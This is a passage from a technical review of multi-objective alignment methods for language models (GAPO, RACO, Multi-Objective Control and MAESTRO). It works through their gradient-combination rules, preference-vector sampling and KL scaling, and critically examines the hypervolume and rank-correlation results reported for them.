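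The surrogate survives with a small repair. If the chain rule goes through the ratios instead, the derivatives are exactly the numbers $I_{m,t}$ and no extra factor appears:

$$\big\|c_1 \nabla_\theta(\text{return}) + c_2 \nabla_\theta(\text{penalty})\big\|^2 \leq \|c_1 \mathbf{u} + c_2 \mathbf{v}\|^2\; \Big\|\frac{\partial \boldsymbol{\rho}}{\partial \theta}\Big\|^2$$

The last factor does not depend on $c_1$ or $c_2$, so the problem that MOC solves stays the same.

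Even with the repair, a step isn't guaranteed to improve both terms, because minimising an upper bound on the norm can give different weights from minimising the norm itself. The counterexample to Sener and Koltun's proof shows this. Sener and Koltun state a full-rank condition that MOC's theorem omits. The condition is plausible for a response of about a hundred tokens and millions of trainable parameters, but it isn't sufficient to guarantee that both terms improve.

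Sampling further weakens the guarantee that a step improves both terms. *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* describes the original method as deterministic, meaning that it uses exact gradients, and develops a separate version for objectives that are averages of random quantities. MOC computes its coefficients from one sampled response at a time, so a step that improves both terms for that response may not improve them on average. Updates for 64 responses with different preference vectors also all change the same parameters.

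### Two other ways to combine gradients

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also combine multiple-gradient descent with PPO in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, but they apply it directly to helpfulness and harmlessness. They object that the plain method improves every objective at the same rate, even if one is nearly finished and another has far to go. It also gives most of the weight to short gradients, which often belong to objectives that have already converged. Their method, GAPO, therefore divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before solving the min-norm problem. Objectives with longer gradients then improve faster. To save memory, GAPO uses only the gradients of the model's last layer.

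With Mistral-7B, plain multiple-gradient descent scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness. GAPO scored 7.48 and 7.92, according to the same reward models used to train it. To include a user's preferences, Li and colleagues replace the min-norm problem with a weighted sum of the normalised gradients. This variant, P-GAPO, beat MORLHF in most tests with balanced weights of 0.4 and 0.6 but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

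*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO losses on fixed preference pairs, so it needs no reward models for training. Its method, RACO, starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, $\mathbf{g}_0$, and adds a correction towards objectives that would otherwise lose out. The correction's length is a fixed fraction $c$ of the length of $\mathbf{g}_0$. Like the earlier conflict-averse gradient descent, RACO chooses the correction's direction by solving a small optimisation problem, which gives each objective a share. RACO then caps each share at the user's weight for that objective. If the weights are (0.8, 0.2), for example, shares of (0.3, 0.7) become (0.3, 0.2), and the less important objective's part of the correction falls from 70% to 40%.

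The table applies these rules to the gradients from the start, (3, 1) and (−1, 1), with weights of (0.7, 0.3). GAPO divides each gradient by its length, and RACO's $c$ is 0.4. The steps have different lengths, so only the signs of the two changes and the ratio between them matter.

| Rule | Step | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (1.80, 1.00) | 6.40 | −0.80 |
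| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GAPO | (0.12, 0.51) | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| P-GAPO | (0.45, 0.43) | 1.79 | −0.02 |
| RACO | (1.22, 1.58) | 5.24 | 0.36 |

GAPO guarantees that all objectives improve together, but it doesn't take the user's weights into account. Adding the weights, as P-GAPO does, removes this guarantee, and in this example harmlessness falls slightly. RACO improves both objectives here while still favouring helpfulness, but if $c$ were 0.1, the correction would be too small and harmlessness would fall.

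Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to points that are stationary for the weighted loss as well as Pareto stationary. It therefore follows the user's weights better than plain multiple-gradient descent, which can stop anywhere on the front. Ordinary training on a weighted sum ends at the same kind of point, so any advantage of RACO must come from how it gets there. One test measured how well models ranked existing summaries, not how well they wrote new ones. The better summary was also the longer one in 60% of the training pairs. RACO had the best front for quality and brevity with both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and capping the shares helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In a safety test judged by GPT-5.1, RACO won most comparisons, but its win rate fell below 50% in some tests with two of the four models.

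Neither GAPO nor RACO gives the preference vector to the model as an input. GAPO's preference-based variant and RACO therefore need a new training run for each preference vector, whereas MOC replaces that family of models with one.

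## Multi-Objective Control: what the experiments found

### Fishing and gathering wood

He and colleagues first tried MOC on a toy task in which an agent either fishes or gathers wood at each of 200 steps. Both activities succeed half the time, and each success earns one unit of the resource. If the agent spends $n$ steps on wood, it can expect $n/2$ units of wood and $(200-n)/2$ fish. These always add up to 100, so the Pareto front is the straight line $x + y = 100$.

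The baseline, Linear PPO, trains a separate agent for each of nine weights on wood, from 0.1 to 0.9, to maximise the weighted sum of the two rewards. If the weight on wood is $w$, the expected sum is

$$w\,\frac{n}{2} + (1-w)\,\frac{200-n}{2} = 100(1-w) + \big(w - \tfrac12\big)\,n$$

The weighted total rises with the time spent on wood when wood's weight is above 0.5, and falls when the weight is below 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, for example, spending all 200 steps on wood earns 60, while spending 120 on wood and 80 on fishing earns 52. The best policy therefore spends all its time on one resource unless the weight is 0.5, where every division of time earns the same total. In the experiment, one resource often dominated Linear PPO's results.

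MOC trained a single agent for all nine weights. Its penalty term pulls the rewards towards the proportions in the preference vector, so the target for (0.6, 0.4) is 60 units of wood and 40 fish. The results lay close to these targets and to the front. The task tests only control, although He and colleagues present the results as success in both optimisation and control. Every policy earns 100 units on average, so an agent that tossed a coin at each step would also reach the front.

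Linear PPO didn't fail at its own goal either, since the corner scores 60 with the given weights and MOC's target scores 52. The comparison favours MOC because it measures both methods by the ratio of the rewards, which only MOC is trained for.

A KL penalty would also make the contrast much smaller. Language-model training normally includes one, but the listed settings for this task do not. If the reference agent chooses wood half the time, the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem chooses wood with probability $\sigma\big((w-\tfrac12)/\beta\big)$. With $\beta$ at 0.2, this is 62% for a weight of 0.6, 73% for 0.7, 82% for 0.8 and 88% for 0.9. Ordinary training on the weighted sum would therefore spread its results almost exactly as MOC is designed to.

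A second test without language, the Fruit-Tree task, had six objectives. An agent moves down a binary tree of depth six to collect six kinds of nutrients. Over five random seeds, MOC had an average hypervolume of 15,606, compared with 5,742 for Linear PPO, again the only baseline. MOC's hypervolume was 2.7 times as large, which is equivalent to a gain of about 18% per objective.

### The main comparison

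For the language-model experiments, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue prompts, using LoRA with a rank of 64. Training at 8-bit precision fit on one RTX A6000 graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The paper gives no training times to support its claim that the method needs about as much computation as RLHF with a single reward.

The reward models were also small. Two versions of GPT-2 large scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and a classifier scored humour. Lee and colleagues, who appear to use the same classifier, note that it favours short, casual replies over long explanations, which conflicts with helpfulness.

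MOC, Rewards-in-Context (RiC) and Rewarded Soups each produced results for the eleven preference vectors on MOC's training list. MORLHF had only five models, with weights of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 on the first objective. The table also gives the average distance between pairs of each method's results, which measures how widely they spread.

| Objectives | Measure | MOC | RiC | MORLHF | Rewarded Soups |
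|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous, helpful | Hypervolume | 14.176 | 6.692 | 6.769 | 6.100 |
| Humorous, helpful | Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humorous, helpful | Average distance | 1.439 | 1.260 | 1.057 | 1.005 |
| Harmless, helpful | Hypervolume | 10.220 | 9.257 | 9.047 | 8.905 |
| Harmless, helpful | Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Harmless, helpful | Average distance | 1.600 | 1.363 | 1.110 | 1.015 |

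MOC had the largest hypervolume on both pairs of objectives. On humour and helpfulness, it more than doubled every baseline's hypervolume, although its results were only 14% further apart than RiC's. Most of that lead must come from higher rewards rather than a wider range of trade-offs. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its lead was 10 to 15%.

The comparison with MORLHF is uneven because extra points can raise hypervolume even if the underlying front is the same. For example, on a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), eleven evenly spaced points have a hypervolume of 0.45 measured from the origin, while five points at MORLHF's weights have 0.37. That is a 22% difference, but it shrinks to 2% when measured from (−1, −1). He and colleagues do not state the reference point for the main results, so the number of points could explain some or all of MOC's 13% lead over MORLHF on harmlessness and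 helpfulness.

It probably can't explain the twofold gap on humour and helpfulness. As in the Panacea experiments, a gap this large suggests that the MORLHF runs fell well short of what they could achieve. A fuller comparison was feasible, since Lee and colleagues trained all eleven MORLHF models with the same base model, on a smaller set of prompts, in about 102 GPU hours. They did not include MOC as a baseline, so their results can't be used to check its numbers independently.

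The average distance between results is stronger evidence for MOC, because the uneven comparison favours MORLHF on this measure. On the straight front, the five points would be about 20% further apart on average than the eleven, since fewer of them lie close together. MOC's results were still 36 to 44% further apart than MORLHF's, but some of this spread may come from worse scores on the less important objective.

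He and colleagues state that MOC "significantly outperforms all the baselines" on Kendall's tau, but their numbers don't support this. MORLHF also scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives, and Rewarded Soups did so on humour and helpfulness. On harmlessness and helpfulness, Rewarded Soups scored 0.96, which means it put one pair of results out of 55 in the wrong order. MOC's p-value is far smaller than MORLHF's (0.00000005 against 0.017) only because MOC had eleven results, which can be ordered in about 40 million ways, while MORLHF had five, which can be ordered in 120.

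RiC was therefore the only method that MOC clearly beat on consistency. RiC's tau of 0.91 on harmlessness and helpfulness looks odd, because eleven results without ties can give 0.89 or 0.93 but not 0.91. Ten results can give 0.91, and the published p-value also fits ten, so one RiC result may be missing, which could have slightly lowered RiC's hypervolume.

The reward models used for training also scored the responses. No people rated the responses, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues found that what appears to be the same harmlessness model rewards refusals of safe questions, so higher harmlessness scores may not mean better answers.

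### New preference vectors

MOC also followed preference vectors outside its training list. In what they describe as a test of interpolation, He and colleagues drew four random groups of weights, with values such as 0.37, and compared the results with RiC's. The training list already includes both corners and every step of 0.1 between them, so a new weight is never more than 0.05 from one used in training. The model still has to process a two-digit decimal and place 0.37, for example, between 0.3 and 0.4.

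MOC ordered its results perfectly in all four groups for both pairs of objectives, while RiC's tau ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. These values are consistent with groups of five vectors, where one misordered pair lowers tau from 1.0 to 0.8. MOC also had a larger hypervolume in every group, but its lead differed considerably from that in the main test.

| Objectives | MOC's lead over RiC, main test | MOC's lead over RiC, new vectors |
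|---|---|---|
| Humorous, helpful | 112% | 2 to 21% |
| Harmless, helpful | 10% | 35 to 60% |

MOC's large lead moved from one pair of objectives to the other. He and colleagues warn against comparing hypervolumes between the two tests because the new vectors don't cover the whole front. Missing parts of the front should make the values smaller, but all of them are larger than in the main test, so the reference point, which is (−3, −3) in the new test, probably changed too. Neither change obviously explains why the two leads swapped places. The evidence supports ranking MOC above RiC, but not any particular margin such as "twice the hypervolume".

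### Other base models and baselines

MOC also worked with newer base models. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the hypervolume was 10.435 with Llama-3 8B and 10.905 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 10.220 with Llama-2 7B. With Qwen, tau was 0.96, so one pair of results was out of order. None of the baselines were run on the newer models, so these tests don't show whether MOC would still outperform them there.

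He and colleagues added two more baselines on Llama-2 7B. MODPO had a hypervolume of 3.745, and MetaAligner, which takes its instructions in words instead of numerical weights, had 3.410. The MODPO figure is almost no help in judging that method, because they trained it only at (0.5, 0.5) to save compute, and the hypervolume of a single model is the area of just one rectangle. On the straight front above, a perfect model at (0.5, 0.5) would score 0.25, compared with 0.45 for eleven perfect results. A fair test would be to train MODPO at several preference vectors or to compare its one result with MOC's at equal weights.

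On Reddit summaries, MOC reached a hypervolume of 17.556 for summary quality and faithfulness, 25% higher than RiC's 14.052. Part of that lead could come from a better base model. MOC used Llama-3 8B, while the paper doesn't say which base model RiC used for this task, though RiC used Llama-2 7B in the dialogue experiments. However, changing from Llama-2 to Llama-3 raised MOC's own hypervolume on dialogue by only 2%.

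MOC's control was much weaker with three objectives (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour) than with two. He et al. tested eleven preference vectors from the corners, edges and interior of the triangle of possible weightings, and compared each objective's weight with its reward.

| Objective | Kendall's tau, MOC | Kendall's tau, RiC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.51 | 0.34 |
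| Humour | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Some of the drop comes from how control is measured. Several test vectors give an objective the same weight, so even perfect control would score only about 0.95 with the usual correction for ties. Rewards on one objective also depend on how the other two share the remaining weight. But a tau of 0.51 means that users who ask for more helpfulness often don't get it. MOC still followed the weights better than RiC on every objective, and its hypervolume was 50.3 compared with 27.6, an advantage of about 22% per objective.

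### What the answers look like

Some of the published examples show a clear change in style. When a user asks how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten, the model with all the weight on helpfulness suggests approaching slowly, distracting the animal with food, or using a pole. With all the weight on humour, it recommends "wearing a really big hat". The response at equal weights, which He and colleagues describe as creative without giving up usefulness, recommends enchantments and leather armour, as if the question were about a video game. It is much less useful than the helpful answer and arguably less funny than the humorous one.

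In other examples, the responses don't match the weights. When asked "Which superpower would you not want?", the model with all the weight on helpfulness lists some common superpowers and says goodbye. At equal weights, it replies with a different question. It answers only when all the weight is on harmlessness, saying it wouldn't want to run fast.

He and colleagues also compare individual answers from MOC and RiC. In one example, the user asks which fruits are good for someone with low potassium. With 97% of the weight on helpfulness, MOC lists bananas, berries, apples, oranges and grapes. RiC says that many fruits are healthy and suggests seeing a doctor. He and colleagues prefer MOC's answer because it gives the requested list. However, berries, apples and grapes are fairly low in potassium, so most of the list is poor advice. A handful of examples can't establish how common such errors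 are, but they show why ratings by reward models, or by researchers who check only whether a response looks helpful, are not enough.

### Removing parts of the method

The most informative experiment on MOC's design removes one of its two training terms at a time. He et al. ran it on Qwen2.5-7B and kept the preference weights in the prompt throughout.

| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
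|---|---|---|
| Weighted return and penalty | 10.905 | 0.96 |
| Weighted return only | 6.334 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.869 | 0.02 |

Without the penalty, MOC is an ordinary prompt-conditioned policy that PPO trains on the weighted sum, so the middle row is a more direct test of MOC's new ideas than any of the outside baselines. Adding the penalty raised the hypervolume by 72% and reduced the number of misordered pairs from 12 out of 55 to one.

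These are large effects, but they come from one base model, and the paper reports no repeated training runs for its language models. The ordinary policy may also be weaker here than it needs to be. Lee and colleagues trained similar policies on the same dialogue data with Llama-2 7B. Their ordinary policy, when trained with a preference distribution concentrated near equal weights, covered as wide a range of harmlessness and helpfulness as their full method, though with somewhat lower rewards.

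The penalty alone gave no control, even though its purpose is to match the rewards to the preference vector. This may be because MOC's normalisation leaves no target above the average reward, so the penalty mostly pushes rewards down. As they fall, the running mean falls too, and the normalised rewards move back up. The model can therefore keep getting worse without reaching its targets, which would fit the very low hypervolume.

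The ablation supports combining the two terms, but none of the variants replaces MOC's min-norm weights with fixed coefficients, so the contribution of multiple-gradient descent remains unknown. In the worked example of an MOC update, the coefficients were about 0.51 and 0.49, so a fixed equal mixture would have produced almost the same step.

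## MAESTRO: choosing which preference vectors to train on

Multi-Objective Control trains on a fixed list of preference vectors, and most other conditioned policies draw theirs from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues show how much this choice can matter by training the same prompt-conditioned policy with different Dirichlet distributions. Setting both parameters to 5, which puts most draws near equal weights, worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front collapsed for humour and helpfulness. Setting both to 0.5, which moves most draws towards the edges, restored it. Gupta and colleagues had found a similar reversal between dialogue and summaries, and left smarter sampling to future work.

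One response is to design a better fixed distribution by hand. *ParetoSlider* (2026), a method for image and video generators, draws preference vectors uniformly from the simplex but sometimes substitutes a corner or a point on an edge, because a continuous distribution never lands exactly there. Another response is to change the sampling rule itself. *Evolutionary Preference Sampling for Pareto Set Learning* (2024) did this to make training converge faster, but for networks that turn a preference vector directly into a solution of an optimisation problem, not for language models.

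MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, adjusts the distribution of preference vectors as the language model trains, continually shifting it towards vectors for which the current model earns low returns.

### How an average can hide bad results

A conditioned policy is usually trained to maximize the expected weighted return, averaged over the preference distribution. Suppose 10% of the sampled preference vectors fall in a region where high returns are hard to get, and a developer has to choose between two policies.

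| | Return in the easy region (90%) | Return in the hard region (10%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even policy | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Neglectful policy | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.3 |

The neglectful policy's average return is 0.16 higher, although its worst return is 0.2 lower. In general, if a policy gains $\Delta$ in the easy region and loses $\Delta$ in a hard region of probability $q$, its average changes by $(1-2q)\Delta$, which is positive whenever $q$ is below one half. A developer could correct the imbalance by sampling the hard region more often, but would have to know where it is before training starts.

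Lee and colleagues prove this as a lemma, but the lemma assumes these two policies are the only candidates. A third policy with returns of 1.2 and 0.5 would be at least as good everywhere, and it would score higher than the neglectful one on both the average and the worst case. The conflict arises only when limited capacity or training time prevents the model from doing well in both regions. The lemma shows that neglect is possible, but finding out how often it happens requires experiments.

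### A contest between the policy and the distribution

MAESTRO replaces the average under one distribution with the lowest average under any distribution in a family:

$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha} \in \mathcal{A}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_\theta)$ is the policy's expected weighted reward when its prompt contains $\mathbf{w}$. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains all Dirichlet parameters between 0.001 and 100. The outer maximisation trains the language model, and the inner minimisation, which Lee and colleagues call the adversary, changes the preference distribution. Training starts with every $\alpha_i$ at 1, which makes the preference distribution uniform, and then alternates between the maximisation and the minimisation.

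The adversary needs to know how the average return changes with $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$. These parameters don't affect the return for any given preference vector, only how often training draws it. The score-function identity, which also underlies REINFORCE, handles this case:

$$\nabla_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(J_{\mathbf{w}} - b)\, \nabla_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}} \log p_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}(\mathbf{w})\big]$$

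Subtracting a baseline $b$, such as the average return, reduces the noise of the estimate. For a Dirichlet distribution, the derivative on the right has a simple form,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}}(\mathbf{w})}{\partial \alpha_i} = \log w_i - \psi(\alpha_i) + \psi(S)$$

where $S$ is the sum of all the parameters and $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. This score averages zero over the distribution. It is positive when $\log w_i$ is higher than its average, so it measures whether a draw gave objective $i$ unusually much weight.

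In each iteration, MAESTRO draws eight preference vectors, generates one response for each, and gives each response a payoff $R_j$. The estimated gradient is

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{j=1}^{8} (R_j - b)\big(\log w_{j,i} - \psi(\alpha_i) + \psi(S)\big)$$

If vectors with a high weight on objective $i$ had below-average payoffs, $\hat{g}_i$ tends to be negative, because raising $\alpha_i$ would make such vectors more common and lower the expected payoff.

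An ordinary gradient step could make a Dirichlet parameter negative, which is not allowed. MAESTRO therefore uses online mirror descent, which balances the gradient against an entropy-based distance from the old parameters $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_k$:

$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}} \left\{ \eta\, \hat{\mathbf{g}}^\top \boldsymbol{\alpha} + \sum_i \Big(\alpha_i \log \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_{k,i}} - \alpha_i + \alpha_{k,i}\Big) \right\}$$

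Setting the derivative to zero gives $\eta \hat{g}_i + \log(\alpha_i/\alpha_{k,i}) = 0$, and so

$$\alpha_{k+1,i} = \alpha_{k,i}\, e^{-\eta \hat{g}_i}$$

Multiplying a positive number by an exponential keeps it positive, so the only remaining correction is to clip values to the range from 0.001 to 100. The step size $\eta$ is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.

The payoff could simply be the weighted reward, but then a reward model with a larger scale would dominate the update. MAESTRO instead compares each response with the other seven in the batch, separately for each objective:

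$$\tilde{r}_{j,m} = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{j' \neq j} \sigma\big(\tau\,(r_{j,m} - r_{j',m})\big), \qquad R_j = \mathbf{w}_j^\top \tilde{\mathbf{r}}_j$$

For very large $\tau$, each comparison is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so $\tilde{r}_{j,m}$ is the share of the other responses that this one beats. MAESTRO sets $\tau$ to 1, which makes the comparisons smoother and keeps some information about the size of the differences.

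The language model then gets an ordinary PPO update on a new batch of 64 responses, with preference vectors drawn from the updated distribution. Each objective has its own value head and its own advantage estimate, and PPO uses their weighted sum:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{m} w_m \hat{A}_{m,t}$$

These advantages come from the raw rewards, since only the adversary's update uses the ranks. Differences in reward scale can still distort the policy's training. Advantage estimation is linear, so the sum above equals the advantage of the weighted reward, with the weighted sum of the value heads' predictions as the baseline. Huang and colleagues found no single best stage for merging objectives in their humanoid experiments, so it isn't clear that merging at the advantage stage is best for language models.

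### An update of the Dirichlet parameters

A small batch with the wasp question shows which way the adversary moves. Suppose both parameters are 1 and MAESTRO draws four preference vectors instead of eight. The model correctly gives D or A at the extremes, but in the middle it gives the dominated answer C instead of B. With these parameters, $\psi(2) - \psi(1) = 1$, so the score for each objective is $1 + \log w_i$.

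| Weight on helpfulness | Answer | Payoff | Payoff minus average | Score, helpfulness | Score, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | D | 0.609 | 0.051 | −1.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | C | 0.502 | −0.056 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | C | 0.498 | −0.059 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.89 | −1.30 |

Multiplying the fourth column by each score column and averaging gives gradients of −0.0108 for helpfulness and −0.0174 for harmlessness. With $\eta$ at 0.1, both parameters rise, from (1, 1) to about (1.0011, 1.0017), so later draws fall slightly more often near the centre, where the model gave its poor answers.

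Each step is tiny, but the steps add up. One pass through BeaverTails' 30,000 training prompts in batches of 64 takes about 470 iterations, and if the gradient were the same every time, the parameters would reach about 1.7 and 2.3. Small steps are also necessary because eight responses to different prompts give a very noisy estimate.

If the model had correctly given B in the middle, both parameters would still have risen by 0.08% each, even though B is the best answer at these weights and more training there could not help. The return is lower in the middle because a compromise is not the best response on either objective. MAESTRO treats a preference vector as hard when its return is low, even if no better response exists. Measuring how far the return falls short of the best possible return would avoid this problem, but that requires knowing the best return for every preference vector, which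 MORLHF needs separate training runs to find.

The rank-based payoff also fails to detect when a model ignores the preference vector altogether. Such a model's responses rank the same on average under every vector, so the expected payoff is always one half and the adversary's updates have no systematic direction. The training distribution should therefore stay close to uniform, apart from noise, until the model starts to respond to the vector.

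This may help explain why a fixed distribution concentrated in the interior of the simplex gave the worst front for humour and helpfulness, even though Lee and colleagues say that the adversary concentrates on conflicting trade-offs there. MAESTRO starts from uniform draws and has an incentive to move inwards only after the model has begun to separate the two objectives. A distribution concentrated at the centre from the start gives the model little opportunity to learn the extremes.

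Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the rank-based payoff makes the adversary's update a heuristic, not an unbiased gradient of the max-min objective. The choice of payoff seems to matter little, since rescaling each reward by its known range gave similar fronts, as did values of $\tau$ from 0.5 to 5. Unlike rescaling, using ranks doesn't require knowing each reward's range in advance.

### Why the adversary is a distribution

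A simpler adversary would find the single worst preference vector and train only on that. The inner minimisation would do the same if it could choose any distribution, since an average can't be lower than its smallest element. But this would not reward improvements at any other vector, and training would switch entirely to a different vector whenever that one became the worst. The model could end up alternating between a few vectors, getting worse at one as it improved at another.

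A Dirichlet distribution with limited parameters always covers a neighbourhood. Lee and colleagues work out the cost of this smoothing. Let $L$ be the most that the return can change when the preference vector moves by one unit, counting the absolute changes in all the weights. The lowest average within the allowed family then exceeds the true worst return by at most

$$L \left( \sqrt{\frac{M}{\alpha_{\max} + 1}} + \frac{2M\alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max}} \right)$$

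With two objectives and limits of 0.001 and 100, this is about $0.14L$, almost all of it from the first term. In the wasp example, $L$ is 0.45 for the policy that always gives the best answer, so the adversary's lowest average is within about 0.06 of the true worst return of 0.70. A higher upper limit would bring that average closer to the worst return. The lower limit keeps the noise in the gradient finite, since the variance of the score grows roughly as $1/\alpha_i^2$ when $\alpha_i$ approaches zero.

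A worst-case method need not end up in a corner of the simplex, training on a single objective. Lee and colleagues found that returns were far higher at the corners than near the centre. A general reason to expect this is that the best possible weighted return at any vector is the maximum of several straight-line functions of the weights, so with two objectives it never rises above the line between its values at the corners. If both corner values are high, the lowest point usually lies between the corners.

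The Dirichlet family also limits what the adversary can target. With two objectives, the distribution has a single peak when both parameters are above 1, and the draws concentrate at the two ends when both are below 1. If the hard preference vectors were the ones that put weights of 0.25 and 0.75 on helpfulness, no setting could concentrate on both and avoid the vectors between them.

### What the guarantee covers

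The main theoretical result assumes that a single model can come close to the best possible return everywhere. Let $V^*(\mathbf{w})$ be the highest return that any setting of the model's parameters can reach at $\mathbf{w}$. The assumption is that some parameters $\theta^*$ satisfy

$$J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_{\theta^*}) \geq V^*(\mathbf{w}) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{w}$$

Lee and colleagues prove that this model is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value of the max-min objective. No model can exceed $V^*(\mathbf{w})$ at any preference vector, so none can beat $\theta^*$ by more than $\varepsilon$ there. The same limit holds for every average over preference vectors, and therefore for the lowest average. If $\varepsilon$ is zero and all the weights are positive, each result is also a supported point of the front.

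Like Panacea's recovery theorem, the result assumes that one set of parameters can serve every preference vector almost perfectly, which is the hard part. It does not establish whether MAESTRO's training will find that model. Nor is it a reason to prefer an adversary to a fixed distribution, since a model that is best at every preference vector also maximises the average under any distribution. The argument for MAESTRO is about models that fall short of this ideal, and for those the guarantee is weak or does not apply.

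Lee and colleagues point out that the converse of the guarantee is false, and the wasp answers give an example. A policy that always gives B has a return of 0.70 at every preference vector. No policy can do better than 0.70 at equal weights, so none can have a higher worst return. The policy that ignores the user's weights is therefore optimal in the worst case, tied with the one that gives D, B or A as appropriate. Bounding the Dirichlet parameters breaks the tie only slightly, because at (100, 100) nearly every draw falls where B is the right answer. The pure max-min objective therefore doesn't require steerability. In practice, MAESTRO's steerability probably comes from the broad distribution at the start of training and from PPO updates that reward the best response to every vector drawn, including the easy ones.

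### The KL penalty in a shared policy

Lee and colleagues also ask whether a shared policy needs the same KL coefficient as a separately trained expert. With a coefficient of $\beta_b$, the ideal expert for objective $m$ multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r_m/\beta_b)$. Now take a shared policy that ignores its preference vector. Training averages the weighted rewards over all draws, so if $\mu_m$ is the average weight on objective $m$, the ideal policy is

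$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Objective $m$ now has a coefficient of $\mu_m/\beta$ instead of $1/\beta_b$. The two are equal if

$$\beta = \beta_b\, \mu_m$$

If the preference distribution is symmetric, every $\mu_m$ is $1/M$, so the KL coefficient should be half the expert's for two objectives and one third of it for three.

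In the wasp example with $\beta_b$ at 0.2, the helpfulness expert favours A over D by a factor of $e^{0.9/0.2}$, or about 90. In a policy that ignores the weights, helpfulness contributes a factor of $e^{0.45/0.2}$, or about 9.5. Halving $\beta$ to 0.1 raises that factor to about 90.

The calculation is exact only for a policy that ignores its preference vector, and the method aims for the opposite. A policy that conditions perfectly on the vector already matches the expert at (1, 0) with the same $\beta$ of 0.2. Halving $\beta$ would then raise the factor for A over D to about 8,100, restraining the policy far less than the expert. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the scaling as a correction for incomplete conditioning. The adversary also changes the average weights during training, so no fixed coefficient stays matched.

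Scaling improved the fronts at KL coefficients of 0.1 on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 0.067 on BeaverTails. This fits the idea that the model had learned to use the weights only partly. But the scaled runs also had a higher target for total KL divergence, so the gain could come partly from greater freedom to move away from the reference model.

### Results over five seeds

The main experiments used Llama-2 7B with LoRA and compared MAESTRO with four other methods over five random seeds. Besides hypervolume and average weighted reward, Lee and colleagues report two measures of how evenly a method performs across preference vectors. The worst return is the lowest weighted reward at any vector tested, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest. The table shows averages and standard deviations on BeaverTails.

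| Objectives | Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Worst return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, helpful | Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 2.03 ± 0.04 |
| Harmless, helpful | Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 1.12 ± 0.02 | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 2.00 ± 0.05 |
| Harmless, helpful | Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.08 | 2.16 ± 0.15 |
| Harmless, helpful | Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.32 ± 0.07 | 1.25 ± 0.07 |
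| Harmless, helpful | MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 1.16 ± 0.02 |
| Humorous, helpful | Rewarded Soups | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 1.00 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 2.00 ± 0.03 |
| Humorous, helpful | Bone Soups | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.23 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 1.82 ± 0.12 |
| Humorous, helpful | Rewards-in-Context | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 0.90 ± 0.05 | −0.05 ± 0.13 | 2.31 ± 0.14 |
| Humorous, helpful | Panacea | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 1.35 ± 0.08 |
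| Humorous, helpful | MAESTRO | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.51 ± 0.04 | 1.08 ± 0.04 | 1.11 ± 0.06 |

MAESTRO came first on every measure for both pairs. Its leads over Bone Soups, the strongest baseline on most measures, are several times the variation between seeds. Few of the other methods have been tested over repeated runs, so this evidence is unusually solid for the field. The ranking at the top also held when Lee and colleagues re-scored the dialogue responses with reward models not used in training.

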